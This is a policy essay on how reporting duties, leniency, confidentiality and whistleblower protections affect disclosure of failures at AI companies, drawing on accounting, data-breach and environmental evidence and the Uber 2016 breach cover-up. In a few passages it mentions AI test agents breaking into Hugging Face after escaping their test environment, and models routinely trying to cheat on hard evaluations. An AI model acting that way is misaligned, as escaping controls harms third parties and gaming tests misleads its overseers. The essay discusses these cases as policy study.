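A reporting duty can be useful even if the fine is small. Of the $100 million, $20 million is damage from the failure itself becoming known, which the company would also suffer if it reported. The rest is the extra loss for having hidden the failure. Without that extra loss, the company would lose $20 million whether it reported the failure or was found out, so it would do better to stay silent unless discovery was certain. The duty makes concealment a breach of the law, which courts, customers and investors can hold against the company. It may therefore encourage reporting more through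 this extra loss than through the fine. Anything that makes discovery more likely, including an employee who might talk, also gives the company more reason to report.

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people often stay silent. The reduction in penalty for reporting may be too small. Some people underestimate the risk of being caught or the size of the penalty, or do not realise that they have done anything reportable. Others correctly judge that nobody is likely to find out.

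The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although individual managers make the decisions. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) find that the way companies pay managers often undermines penalties on either the company or the managers. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's release may care little about a possible lawsuit in three years.

### Who decides that an incident is reportable

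Critics object that the company interprets for itself when it must report. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers took advantage of unclear rules about safety defects. Manufacturers under investigation by the US road safety regulator denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers and argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

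The AI laws leave similar room for argument. Arnold and Llerena applied the deception clause to the Hugging Face break-in and found each part of the clause open to dispute. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might have just used every available means to finish the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in.

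Their deeper criticism is that these laws make a company settle questions such as whether a model deceived its developer, or how dangerous it is, before the company knows whether a report is due. Investigators often need more information to answer those questions, and an incident report is supposed to supply it.

Clearer and wider triggers would help. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. They also suggest covering unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Regulators would be able to revise the list and demand details. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a regulator might ask for details that California's short report form would not provide, such as how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape and whether earlier incidents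 should have warned it.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow trigger to avoid flooding the agency with reports. Gailmard and colleagues agree, but their narrow list includes security breaches and malicious behaviour by a model, so it would cover some events that California leaves out. How wide the trigger should be depends largely on how much work each report takes to write and read. An agency that supervises a few frontier developers could surely handle a report of every stolen model, but it might not keep up with a report of every test in which a model cheated, since the evaluation group METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks.

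A staged deadline also removes an excuse for not reporting. The company sends a brief notice soon after it discovers a failure, even if it knows very little, and completes the report once it has investigated. The notice lets the regulator decide whether to step in, and engineers don't have to write a long report during an emergency.

### The incentive not to look

In the 1990s the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. When Coors disclosed them, the state sought more than $1 million in fines, even though regulators would never have known about the emissions without the review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to illustrate why companies may prefer not to investigate themselves. An investigation leaves evidence that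 a regulator can find, which raises the company's chance of being fined.

An example with invented numbers shows how their argument works. A company is causing $30 million of harm. It could fix the problem for $20 million, but only after an investigation to find the cause. The regulator has a 30% chance of discovering the harm if the company investigates, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Suppose the fine is $100 million. A company that has investigated faces an expected fine of $30 million if it leaves the problem alone, which equals the harm, so it spends $20 million on the fix. A company that has not investigated faces an expected fine of only $10 million. It does better by not investigating, although investigating and fixing the problem would leave society $10 million better off, minus the cost of the investigation.

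Their remedy is a higher fine for companies that did not investigate. If that fine is $300 million, a company that doesn't investigate also expects to pay $30 million (10% of $300 million), so it no longer gains by staying ignorant. Tripling the fine for everyone would be cruder, because a company that had investigated would then expect to pay $90 million and might spend nearly that much to fix $30 million of harm.

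The problem could be worse for AI incidents that are already over. A company that searches old test logs may find a break-in that it can no longer undo. The search might help it prevent the next one, but the company would then have something to report. Kolt and colleagues similarly worry that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Some companies look anyway, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its old test runs, but lawmakers can't assume that all will.

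Arlen and Kraakman found the same difficulty in the ordinary rule that makes companies liable for their employees' misconduct. The rule gives a company a reason to monitor its staff, because monitoring can prevent misconduct, but also a reason not to, because monitoring can expose misconduct that happens anyway. They therefore propose explicit duties to monitor, investigate and report, backed by high penalties that are reduced for companies that fulfil those duties. A company that does everything required would still pay for the harm, so it would still have a reason to prevent misconduct.

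This answers the objection in principle, but a regulator has to be able to tell how hard the company looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging this from what the regulator can observe, such as how the violation came to light, whether the company disclosed it and what the company did to correct it. This may be easier for AI than for pollution, because tests leave logs and an inspector could check whether anyone had reviewed them. A law could require developers to keep the logs of agent tests for a fixed period and review a set share of them. Arnold and Llerena likewise want minimum standards for risk assessments, which California's law does not set, because a duty that applies only after an assessment otherwise rewards companies for skipping the assessment.

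### Leniency and confidentiality

A law can also lower fines for companies that report their own violations. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency began to waive the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of a violation if a company's regular audits had found the problem. The company had to disclose it within 10 days, without prompting, and correct it within 60. It also had to take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. A company that met the other conditions but had found the violation some other way had that part of its fine cut by 75%. Repeated violations did not qualify, nor did any that had caused or might cause serious harm.

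Companies used the policy, but Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations they disclosed were minor compared with those the agency's own audits uncovered. The reporting model would predict this if companies thought the discount too small to justify confessing to anything serious. The finding also fits the policy's terms, which excluded serious harm.

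More generous leniency could backfire. Guerrero and Innes studied how US state laws on self-auditing affected toxic pollution between 1989 and 2003. Limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce pollution, as did legal privilege for the contents of audits. Sweeping immunity increased it, because companies had less reason to prevent it. Admati and colleagues make a similar objection to penalty discounts in general. If misconduct is profitable and enforcement is weak, a lower penalty for companies that report themselves can make misconduct even more profitable.

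For AI, the safest form of leniency is probably a reduced penalty for incidents that a company reports promptly and fully. Gailmard and colleagues would withhold the reduction in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the reduction should be larger when the authority is less likely to discover the offence on its own. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty must fall by 80% before reporting is worthwhile, but if the chance is 50%, a 50% reduction is enough. A company that confesses when investigators are already close should therefore get a much smaller reduction.

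For a large AI company, the main harms from reporting a failure may be lost customers and press coverage, which a regulator's leniency does not prevent. Confidentiality reduces both. Kolt and colleagues propose giving government the full report and other developers only the safety lessons, without commercial details or the company's name. They concede that readers may sometimes guess the company from the tests described. Only developers that contribute reports would receive other developers' reports, so companies would also benefit somewhat from reporting.

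If confidentiality halves the cost of reporting, as in the last row of the table, the company will report failures that it would otherwise have hidden, but the public may never hear of them. That may be a good trade-off for a flaw that other companies can fix quietly. It is harder to defend if people outside the industry are in danger, or if the regulator does nothing with the report. Arnold and Llerena accept the need to protect trade secrets but want regulators to have the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies. They point out that outside experts, including employees of competing laboratories, raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in because they could discuss it openly.

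### Near misses

A regulator can learn as much from a near miss, where harm was possible but did not occur, as from a disaster. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in medicine are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An AI agent that escapes its test environment without damaging anything would also be a near miss.

Near misses are also the easiest incidents for a company to hide, since there is no victim to complain. Suppose reporting one would cost $1 million and being caught hiding it would cost $5 million, but the chance of being caught is only 2%. The expected cost of silence is $100,000, so the company will report only if reporting costs less than that. Heavy fines are an unattractive way to close the gap because they would severely punish a company over an event that hurt nobody. Making reporting cheap and safe is more promising, and Wei and Heim find wide agreement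 that near-miss reporting should carry no punishment.

However, the same report may also help a regulator hold the company responsible. Companies that fear a fine will admit less, but if the regulator promises never to impose one, it loses a way to deter carelessness. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, but a law could make it compulsory and let companies send the reports in batches with the details anonymised, an approach that Arnold and Llerena favour for many less urgent incidents. A regulator would then learn how often agents escape their test environments without requiring companies to admit each escape separately.

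## The case for insider disclosure

A company that has decided to conceal a failure will not report it, whatever the law requires. But its staff still know about it, and the engineers who run the tests and read the logs usually see the evidence first. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, based an open letter on this point, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They argued that until governments oversaw the companies effectively, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

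California and the EU have since created reporting duties, so the first part of this argument is now weaker. But a reporting duty covers events specified in advance, while an employee can describe a danger that no legislator thought of, or one that isn't an event. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, anonymous insiders disclosed in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. Nobody had been hurt, so a duty to report incidents would not have covered it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that insiders are probably the only way to learn whether a company keeps its voluntary safety commitments.

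LawAI describes whistleblower laws as an inexpensive way for a government to gather information. The government does not need to know what to ask for, as long as the law makes it safe enough for insiders to speak. How safe they are depends on how broadly the law defines a protected disclosure. An early draft of the California policy report by Bommasani and colleagues seemed to protect whistleblowers who disclosed dangerous but legal activity only if the company had broken its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Protection for California employees outside the safety teams still depends partly on company policy, so a vague safety framework gives them fewer breaches to report.

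### The insider's decision

An insider has to weigh the chance of getting a failure corrected against the chance of losing a career. Let V be the value, in money, that the insider places on correction, and a the chance that speaking will achieve it. R is the reward the insider can expect, t is the chance of retaliation and L is what retaliation would cost. The insider speaks if

a × V + R > t × L

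V is the most the person would give up to see the problem fixed, so it includes conscience as well as self-interest. The chance a includes only the difference that speaking makes, so it is close to zero if a colleague is about to disclose the same thing. L can be very large at an AI company, where much of the pay is in shares. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. LawAI points out that even an agreement that a court would refuse to enforce can deter employees, because they can't be sure how the court will rule.

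Suppose an engineer would give up $500,000 to see a failure corrected and thinks speaking up has a 20% chance of getting it corrected. Speaking up is then worth $100,000 to the engineer. If the engineer also expects a 40% chance of retaliation costing $1 million, the expected cost is $400,000, so the engineer stays silent.

| Invented example | Expected benefit of speaking | Expected cost | Does the engineer speak? |
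|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | $400,000 | No |
| Chance of correction rises to 60% | $300,000 | $400,000 | No |
| Chance of retaliation falls to 15% | $100,000 | $150,000 | No |
| Both changes | $300,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| 20% chance of receiving 30% of a $1 million fine | $160,000 | $400,000 | No |
| 20% chance of receiving 10% of a $300 million fine | $6.1 million | $400,000 | Yes |

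In this example, neither better protection nor a more responsive authority is enough alone. A law against retaliation may achieve little if employees expect the authority to ignore them.

The last two rows use the share of penalties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays to whistleblowers, 10% to 30%. That share of California's maximum fine would not change this engineer's mind, while the same share of the EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover would outweigh everything else. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends rewards of this kind for AI, but only alongside penalties large enough to cancel what a company gains by breaking the law. The reward must also be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the fine, collect the reward and share the profit.

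### How many people know

To keep a failure hidden, a company needs everyone who knows about it to stay silent. If each of n people has an independent 2% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98^n

If each person who knows about a failure independently has a 2% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is about 64% for 50 people and about 10% for five. Each of the five would need an 18% chance of speaking to match the larger group. A hypothetical company that reports a failure only if it puts the chance of discovery above 20% would therefore report one that 50 potential whistleblowers knew about and hide one that five knew about.

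The 2% is only an illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar calculation to study how long large conspiracies could last. He estimated the yearly chance of a leak per person from three real scandals. The estimates ranged from about four in a million for the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme to about one in 4,000 for unsound forensic work at the FBI. At the higher rate, 50 people would have only a 1.2% chance of a leak in a year. Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that made these estimates low, such as counting all 30,000 agency staff as knowing about PRISM. At such low rates, the chance of a leak is roughly proportional to the number of people who know, so cutting the group from 50 to five reduces that chance by about 90%.

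Restricting access to information also makes the people who still have it easier to identify. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI reportedly gives a version of ChatGPT access to internal documents and to employees' Slack and email messages. When a news story reveals internal information, the security team can use this version to find which files contained it and who could open them. A list of five suspects is much more useful to a company than a list of 50. If fear of being traced lowers each person's chance of speaking from 2% to 1%, the chance that at least one of the five speaks falls to about 5%.

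Large rewards could encourage this secrecy. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager finds a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. If the reward for reporting is very large, the manager tells nobody, and the defect is neither fixed nor reported. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) presents a model with a more mixed result, in which stronger incentives for whistleblowers reduce misconduct but also lead managers to mislead their own staff. Both results are theoretical. Such secrecy would also harm an AI developer, since engineers can't fix a flaw they don't know about.

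The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently, which is doubtful. Colleagues share a manager, a confidentiality agreement and an impression of how the last person who complained was treated. Suppose half of all teams are so fearful that nobody will speak up, while in the other half each person has a 4% chance of doing so. The average is still 2%, but the chance that someone in a team of 50 speaks up falls from 64% to about 43%. For a team of five, the chance barely changes.

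Insiders may also leave disclosure to each other. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which one player divided up a sum of money. Some other players, the insiders, knew the size of the sum and could pay to reveal it to players who did not. About 60% of insiders revealed it when no one else could. When a second insider could also speak, and speaking helped only other people, the share fell to 20%. If the two had decided independently at that rate, the chance of at least one speaking would have been 36%, still below the 60% for a single insider. The share did not fall when speaking was in the insider's own interest, so a personal reward might reduce the problem.

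*Reporting Fraud*, a study of managers' decisions to report fraud, also found that managers were more likely to report if nobody else knew, but only when the evidence was strong. This is a problem for revealing AI failures, because the clearest evidence may be in a log that a whole team has read. But one person's disclosure can also encourage others to come forward. The thirteen signatories of the open letter shared the risk by acting together, although someone still had to suggest it.

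### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

Most of this reasoning depends on what insiders want and fear. To find out, Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the outcome. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Where facts were missing, they gave a range whose lower figure assumed the feature was absent in every unclear case.

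At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and about four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half first told someone inside the organisation and half first told someone outside, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly. Speaking out damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, although it helped the careers of at least 17%.

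At least 87% of the 30 people appeared to have a moral motive, and only 27% a financial one. The low share with a financial motive is weak evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The deterrents included fear of retaliation (at least 43%), social pressure (at least 47%) and doubt that anyone would act on what they said (at least 40%). The last figure supports treating the chance that the problem will be corrected as a separate factor in the decision to disclose.

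These figures cover only people who spoke up and succeeded in exposing something. Colleagues who stayed silent may have had the same morals and the same fears, so we cannot conclude from the 87% that a moral motive makes someone speak. Beri and Baker recorded what they could about those colleagues but found too little to publish as data. The lists also favour famous cases, and retaliation can make a case famous, so an ordinary employee's chance of suffering it may be lower than 57%. It may instead be higher if retaliation has silenced the people it hit hardest.

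Thirty cases is also a small sample. Even if the researchers had drawn them from all whistleblowers, finding retaliation in 17 of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 75%. The study is better evidence of how whistleblowing can unfold than of how often each outcome occurs.

### What silence can mean

An authority may receive few complaints about a company even when much is wrong there. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) explains why. In its model, an authority relies on a potential whistleblower for information about someone who may be misbehaving, such as a manager. The manager threatens to punish the whistleblower if the authority intervenes.

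If the authority inspects a team only after a complaint, the manager can infer from any inspection that someone complained. This makes the manager's threat of retaliation very effective. Nobody complains, so no inspection follows and the manager never has to carry out the threat. The authority therefore cannot distinguish the most intimidated teams from the best-run ones.

Their remedy is to make inspections reveal less about who complained. For example, the authority could inspect 10% of teams without a complaint and only 30% of teams with one. An employee in an inspected team can then plausibly deny having complained. The manager must either drop the threat or sometimes punish people who said nothing, which also hurts the manager. Once complaints begin to arrive, the authority can raise both rates, perhaps to 30% and 90%. An inspection is still three times as likely after a complaint, so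 it gives the manager no better evidence than before.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a related idea in a phone survey of workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had complained. Researchers can still work out the true total because they know what share of answers was changed. If 60 of 1,000 workers complain and the system turns 20% of the other 940 answers into complaints, it records 248 complaints, and the researchers can calculate that 60 were real.

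With this cover, reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% of workers to nearly 6%. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271% from 1.8%, and reports of threats by 45% from 9.9%. Most workers who would report physical or sexual harassment with this cover therefore stayed silent when asked directly. AI engineers have more money and more alternative employers than garment workers, so intimidation may affect them less. But a small number of disclosures from an AI company is weak evidence that it has few failures, unless the number stays small after protection improves.

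### Partial knowledge and grudges

An engineer may see a model fail a test and never learn that another team fixed the problem. Even an engineer who is right about a failure may struggle to prove it. Regulators have to concentrate on the most credible cases, so an employee needs stronger evidence to persuade them than to persuade the company's compliance staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018). At least 90% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied understood the general scope of the wrongdoing, but people who knew only part of it may have given up before anyone heard of them.

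Partial information from an employee can still be useful to an authority that can demand the company's records or compare several tips. Beri and Baker also propose an advice service to help employees judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken a rule. Such advice would matter for AI because an employee might not know whether an unreleased model is dangerous enough for the rules to apply.

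Beri and Baker also found signs of a grudge in at least ten of their 30 cases. At least 26 of the insiders had a moral motive, so at least six had both. *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) finds that the best way for a regulator to respond to tips depends on why people send them. Motive matters less, however, if the regulator can check the claim. If a resentful engineer names a test run and its date, the regulator can look it up, which is easier than assessing a general account of a careless culture.

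Rewards might encourage people to invent failures. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* notes that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several US programmes, and recommends that larger rewards come with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports. Beri and Baker point out that the most important factor is how often false tips succeed. A company that expects fines whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. Sorting true tips from false ones takes staff, and the SEC had an estimated 30 to 50 people to process the nearly 25,000 tips it received in its 2024 financial year. A US office for AI would presumably receive far fewer tips, but its staff would have to understand the technology.

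### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Companies have a stronger objection to disclosures that reveal how their models work. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee. A public warning might also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. An engineer can often avoid this by reporting that a model gives effective help with a weapon and not publishing the prompts that produced that help, but an investigator may need those prompts to confirm the claim.

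Bullock and Arnold therefore recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures. Companies would have less reason to fear leaks, and employees could be more confident that someone competent would read what they sent. In the decision model, such an office raises the chance of correction and reduces the risk of retaliation, both of which the engineer in the table would need.

Supporters disagree about whether a government channel should be the only protected route. LawAI suggests that making it exclusive would help address companies' concerns. The signatories of the open letter agreed to use confidential channels first, once companies had set up adequate ones leading to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, but wanted to keep the right to go public if those channels failed. An exclusive channel protects secrets better, but it leaves the public dependent on an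 authority that may be slow, overworked or unwilling to act. Transformer observes that whistleblowers usually approach the press only after trying official routes, which suggests that a right to go public would not lead most insiders to go to the press first.

Anonymity can also reduce the risk to the insider. Beri and Baker recommend letting people send tips through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform, and either could let investigators ask further questions. Only four of their 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those lost it. Famous cases probably understate how many people want it, since an anonymous source makes a less memorable story. AIWI counted 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists about AI companies in about a year, compared with six named cases over a much longer period. But no platform can hide an insider's identity if only five people could have provided the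 information.

### Disclosure that comes too late

Insiders often speak long after a problem begins. Continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in the 19 of Beri and Baker's cases where its end date was known. At least two-thirds of all 30 whistleblowers first told someone within a year of discovering the problem, so much of the delay may have come before they found out or after they first spoke. Grimes recounts that between 1992 and 1997 Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI about unsound forensic work, but the scandal became public only in 1998.

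Employees could report sooner to an office that accepts incomplete evidence, because they would spend less time gathering proof. But a faster channel won't help if managers or officials don't act on the first warning. Some AI incidents may also be over within hours. An insider who reports one a week later cannot prevent the damage, but may still reveal a weakness that the company has not fixed. If a danger is found in testing, an insider can report it before any harm occurs.

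## Do companies report failures that will cost them?

A reporting duty is hardest to enforce when a company knows about a failure and would lose money by admitting it. Such cases are also hard to study, because a successfully hidden failure leaves no public record. Accounting and data security are partial exceptions, because errors in published accounts often come out years later and stolen data tends to turn up outside the company. Researchers can then check what the company reported when it first had the chance.

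### Weaknesses in accounting controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at large public companies such as Enron and WorldCom. According to Accounting Today, Section 404 of the Act makes managers responsible for assessing their company's internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Outside auditors must also give an opinion on these controls, except at the smallest public companies. A company must report any material weakness, a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. For example, one employee might be able to both approve an invoice and record the payment. The company must report the weakness even if it has not yet caused an error, whereas California's AI law mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred.

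Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested whether companies comply. They studied companies that had restated (corrected) their published financial statements and whose errors the researchers could link to control weaknesses that existed at the time. All of these companies therefore had a weakness to report, but only 32.4% reported one in the control reports they filed during the period of the errors. The others, and their auditors, stated that the controls were effective. The share that reported also fell over time, so a drop in reported weaknesses across the market may not mean that controls improved.

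A reporting rate of about a third is low for a duty that comes with a compulsory audit. Some of the companies that didn't report had probably not found the weakness, while others may have concealed it. Rice and Weber tried to separate the two explanations by looking at which companies reported. Companies whose auditors put in more effort were more likely to report, which suggests that looking harder helps. Companies that needed to raise outside capital were less likely to report. Needing capital does not make a weakness harder to find, so this suggests that some managers chose to hide weaknesses or not to look for them.

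Larger companies and those that paid their auditors more for non-audit services also reported less often. Companies in poor financial health and those that had recently changed their managers or auditors reported more often. A new manager may find it easier to report an old weakness because they had no part in missing or hiding it.

The study covers only companies whose errors eventually came out. Rice and Weber acknowledge that companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement may behave differently. Hindsight may also make a weakness look more obvious than it was.

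*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, a later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, covered 659 companies that filed restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010, according to Global Compliance News (2015). Only 134, about a fifth, had reported weaknesses beforehand. Those companies were more likely to face penalties than the ones that had reported nothing, according to the American Accounting Association. The researchers suggest that managers who have reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

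The economic model of self-reporting recommends the opposite, a lower penalty for those who come forward. The companies that reported may have had worse weaknesses, which could explain some of the difference. But a manager who looked at the enforcement record would have had little reason to think that honesty was safer. The researchers call for stricter enforcement but concede that this would be difficult because judging a control system involves so much discretion.

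### What breach notification laws require

Data breaches are closer to AI incidents because they are single events rather than standing weaknesses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the national data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. An organisation that does not yet have all the facts can send them in stages. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, and keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

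Actual fines for late notice have been much smaller. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 in 2021 for reporting a breach 22 days late, and the Irish authority fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020. Twitter's delay began when staff did not promptly alert the data protection officer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the duty so that organisations would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so.

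The United States has no general federal breach notification law. Each state has its own, with its own definition of personal data and its own deadline. The SEC has also long expected public companies to disclose cyberattacks that are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Since December 2023, companies have had to do so within four business days of deciding that an attack is material, which gives them some influence over their own deadline.

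### Measuring concealed cyberattacks

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines how often companies hide attacks, using 276 attacks on 156 US public companies between 2010 and 2015. For each attack, the researchers checked when the company learned of it and who made it public. They counted an attack as withheld if the company knew about it for at least two days without disclosing it, and an outsider then discovered it. These outsiders included customers whose data had been stolen and sometimes the hackers themselves. The retailer Target, for instance, confirmed a breach of 40 million customers' payment cards in 2013 only after others had found it.

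| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then discovered | Discovered, and called immaterial by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 143 | 47 | 86 |
| Change in share price over about three days | −0.33% | −1.47% | +0.27% |
| Change in share price over about a month | −0.72% | −3.56% | +0.95% |
| Average severity (0 to 10) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Financial analysts following the company | 14 | 10 | 19 |

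Relative to the market, share prices fell about five times as much after withheld attacks as after disclosed ones. Some of that fall could be investors punishing secrecy, but the withheld attacks also scored as more severe on an index based on the type and amount of data stolen, though the difference is small and statistically weak. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose mild attacks and withhold severe ones.

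This pattern could also arise partly because outsiders probably never notice when a company hides a minor attack. The withheld attacks that researchers can see would then tend to be severe, even if companies were as likely to hide minor attacks as severe ones.

For the same reason, the study's numbers understate concealment. Excluding attacks that companies called immaterial, companies withheld 47 of 190, or about 25%. The data leave out attacks that companies hid and nobody discovered. If outsiders had discovered only one in five withheld attacks, companies would have disclosed 143 attacks and withheld 235, or 62% of the total.

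Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors must be before a company prefers to disclose. Investors who hear nothing from a company cannot tell whether it has been attacked, so they discount its shares slightly. If q is the probability they assign to a hidden attack, the discount is q times the average damage of hidden attacks. A manager who wants to protect the share price discloses an attack only if its damage is smaller than this discount, so the threshold for disclosure is where the two are equal.

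The average fall after discovery of a withheld attack, 3.56%, serves as the estimate of hidden damage. To find the threshold, the researchers assume that disclosed damage is spread evenly between zero and the threshold. The average disclosed loss of 0.72% is then half the threshold, which is therefore 1.44%. This gives

q = 1.44 / 3.56 ≈ 40%

By this estimate, managers disclose when investors already think there is a 40% chance of an attack. Investors are rarely that suspicious of any one company, so staying silent is usually better for its share price. The 40% is rough, partly because the 3.56% includes any punishment for secrecy, which would make the estimate too low. The model also assumes that outsiders never discover a hidden attack, although the study depends on attacks they did discover.

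Hiding an attack also lets a company avoid lawsuits, unless someone finds out. Companies that do not disclose usually say the attack was immaterial, but *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that the real reason is probably litigation, which follows disclosure almost automatically.

The companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts following them, more entrenched managers and more past weaknesses in their accounting controls. Technology companies were more likely to disclose. The researchers used technology companies as a stand-in for companies at high risk of lawsuits, but they note that technology companies may just be better at finding attacks.

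A clear legal duty to report seems to change what managers do. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were inclined to trade their company's shares on knowledge of an undisclosed attack when disclosure depended more on their own judgement, but were less likely to do so when state law clearly required the company to report it. The finding concerns insider trading, not concealment, but it supports the case for reporting triggers that leave little room for interpretation.

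### Uber's 2016 breach

The concealment of a data breach at Uber is unusually well documented because federal prosecutors put the company's security chief on trial. It happened while a regulator was investigating Uber for the same kind of failure.

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in publicly visible code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The hacker used the key to take the details of about 50,000 drivers from Uber's data store. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an investigation. In May 2015 it demanded information about any other unauthorised access to personal data, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. New York's attorney general fined Uber $20,000 in January 2016 for failing to disclose the 2014 breach promptly.

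Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, joined Uber as chief security officer in April 2015. He supervised the company's answers to the FTC and testified to it under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, two hackers emailed him to say that Uber had been hacked again and to ask for money. They had got into Uber's private GitHub account, found another key and copied the records of about 57 million people, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

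Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Staff were to tell anyone outside the security group that the investigation did not exist. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that falsely stated they had taken none. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but did not tell the general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the hackers had just taken unencrypted data.

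Kalanick's role in the decision not to disclose the breach is less clear. He learned of the breach in November 2016, but a source told Reuters that a board committee had cleared him and the general counsel of involvement in that decision, as Fortune (2017) reported.

The breach came to light after Uber changed its leadership. Investors forced Kalanick out in June 2017, and Dara Khosrowshahi replaced him in September. Uber's board had meanwhile hired an outside law firm to investigate the security team, and the firm found the hack and the failure to disclose it, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Paid Hackers to Hide Breach of 50 Million Customer, Driver Records* (2017). When Khosrowshahi asked Sullivan about the hack, Sullivan gave him a false account that left out how much data the hackers had taken. Khosrowshahi learned the truth and removed Sullivan. He told the public and the authorities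 on 21 November 2017, which was 372 days after the hackers' email.

Uber conceded that it had been legally obliged to report the breach. Neither that duty nor an open federal investigation had revealed it, and the court's account of the facts includes no employee who went to an authority or the press. Concealment also hurt others, because after Uber paid the hackers, they broke into the training company Lynda.com and tried to extort money from it too.

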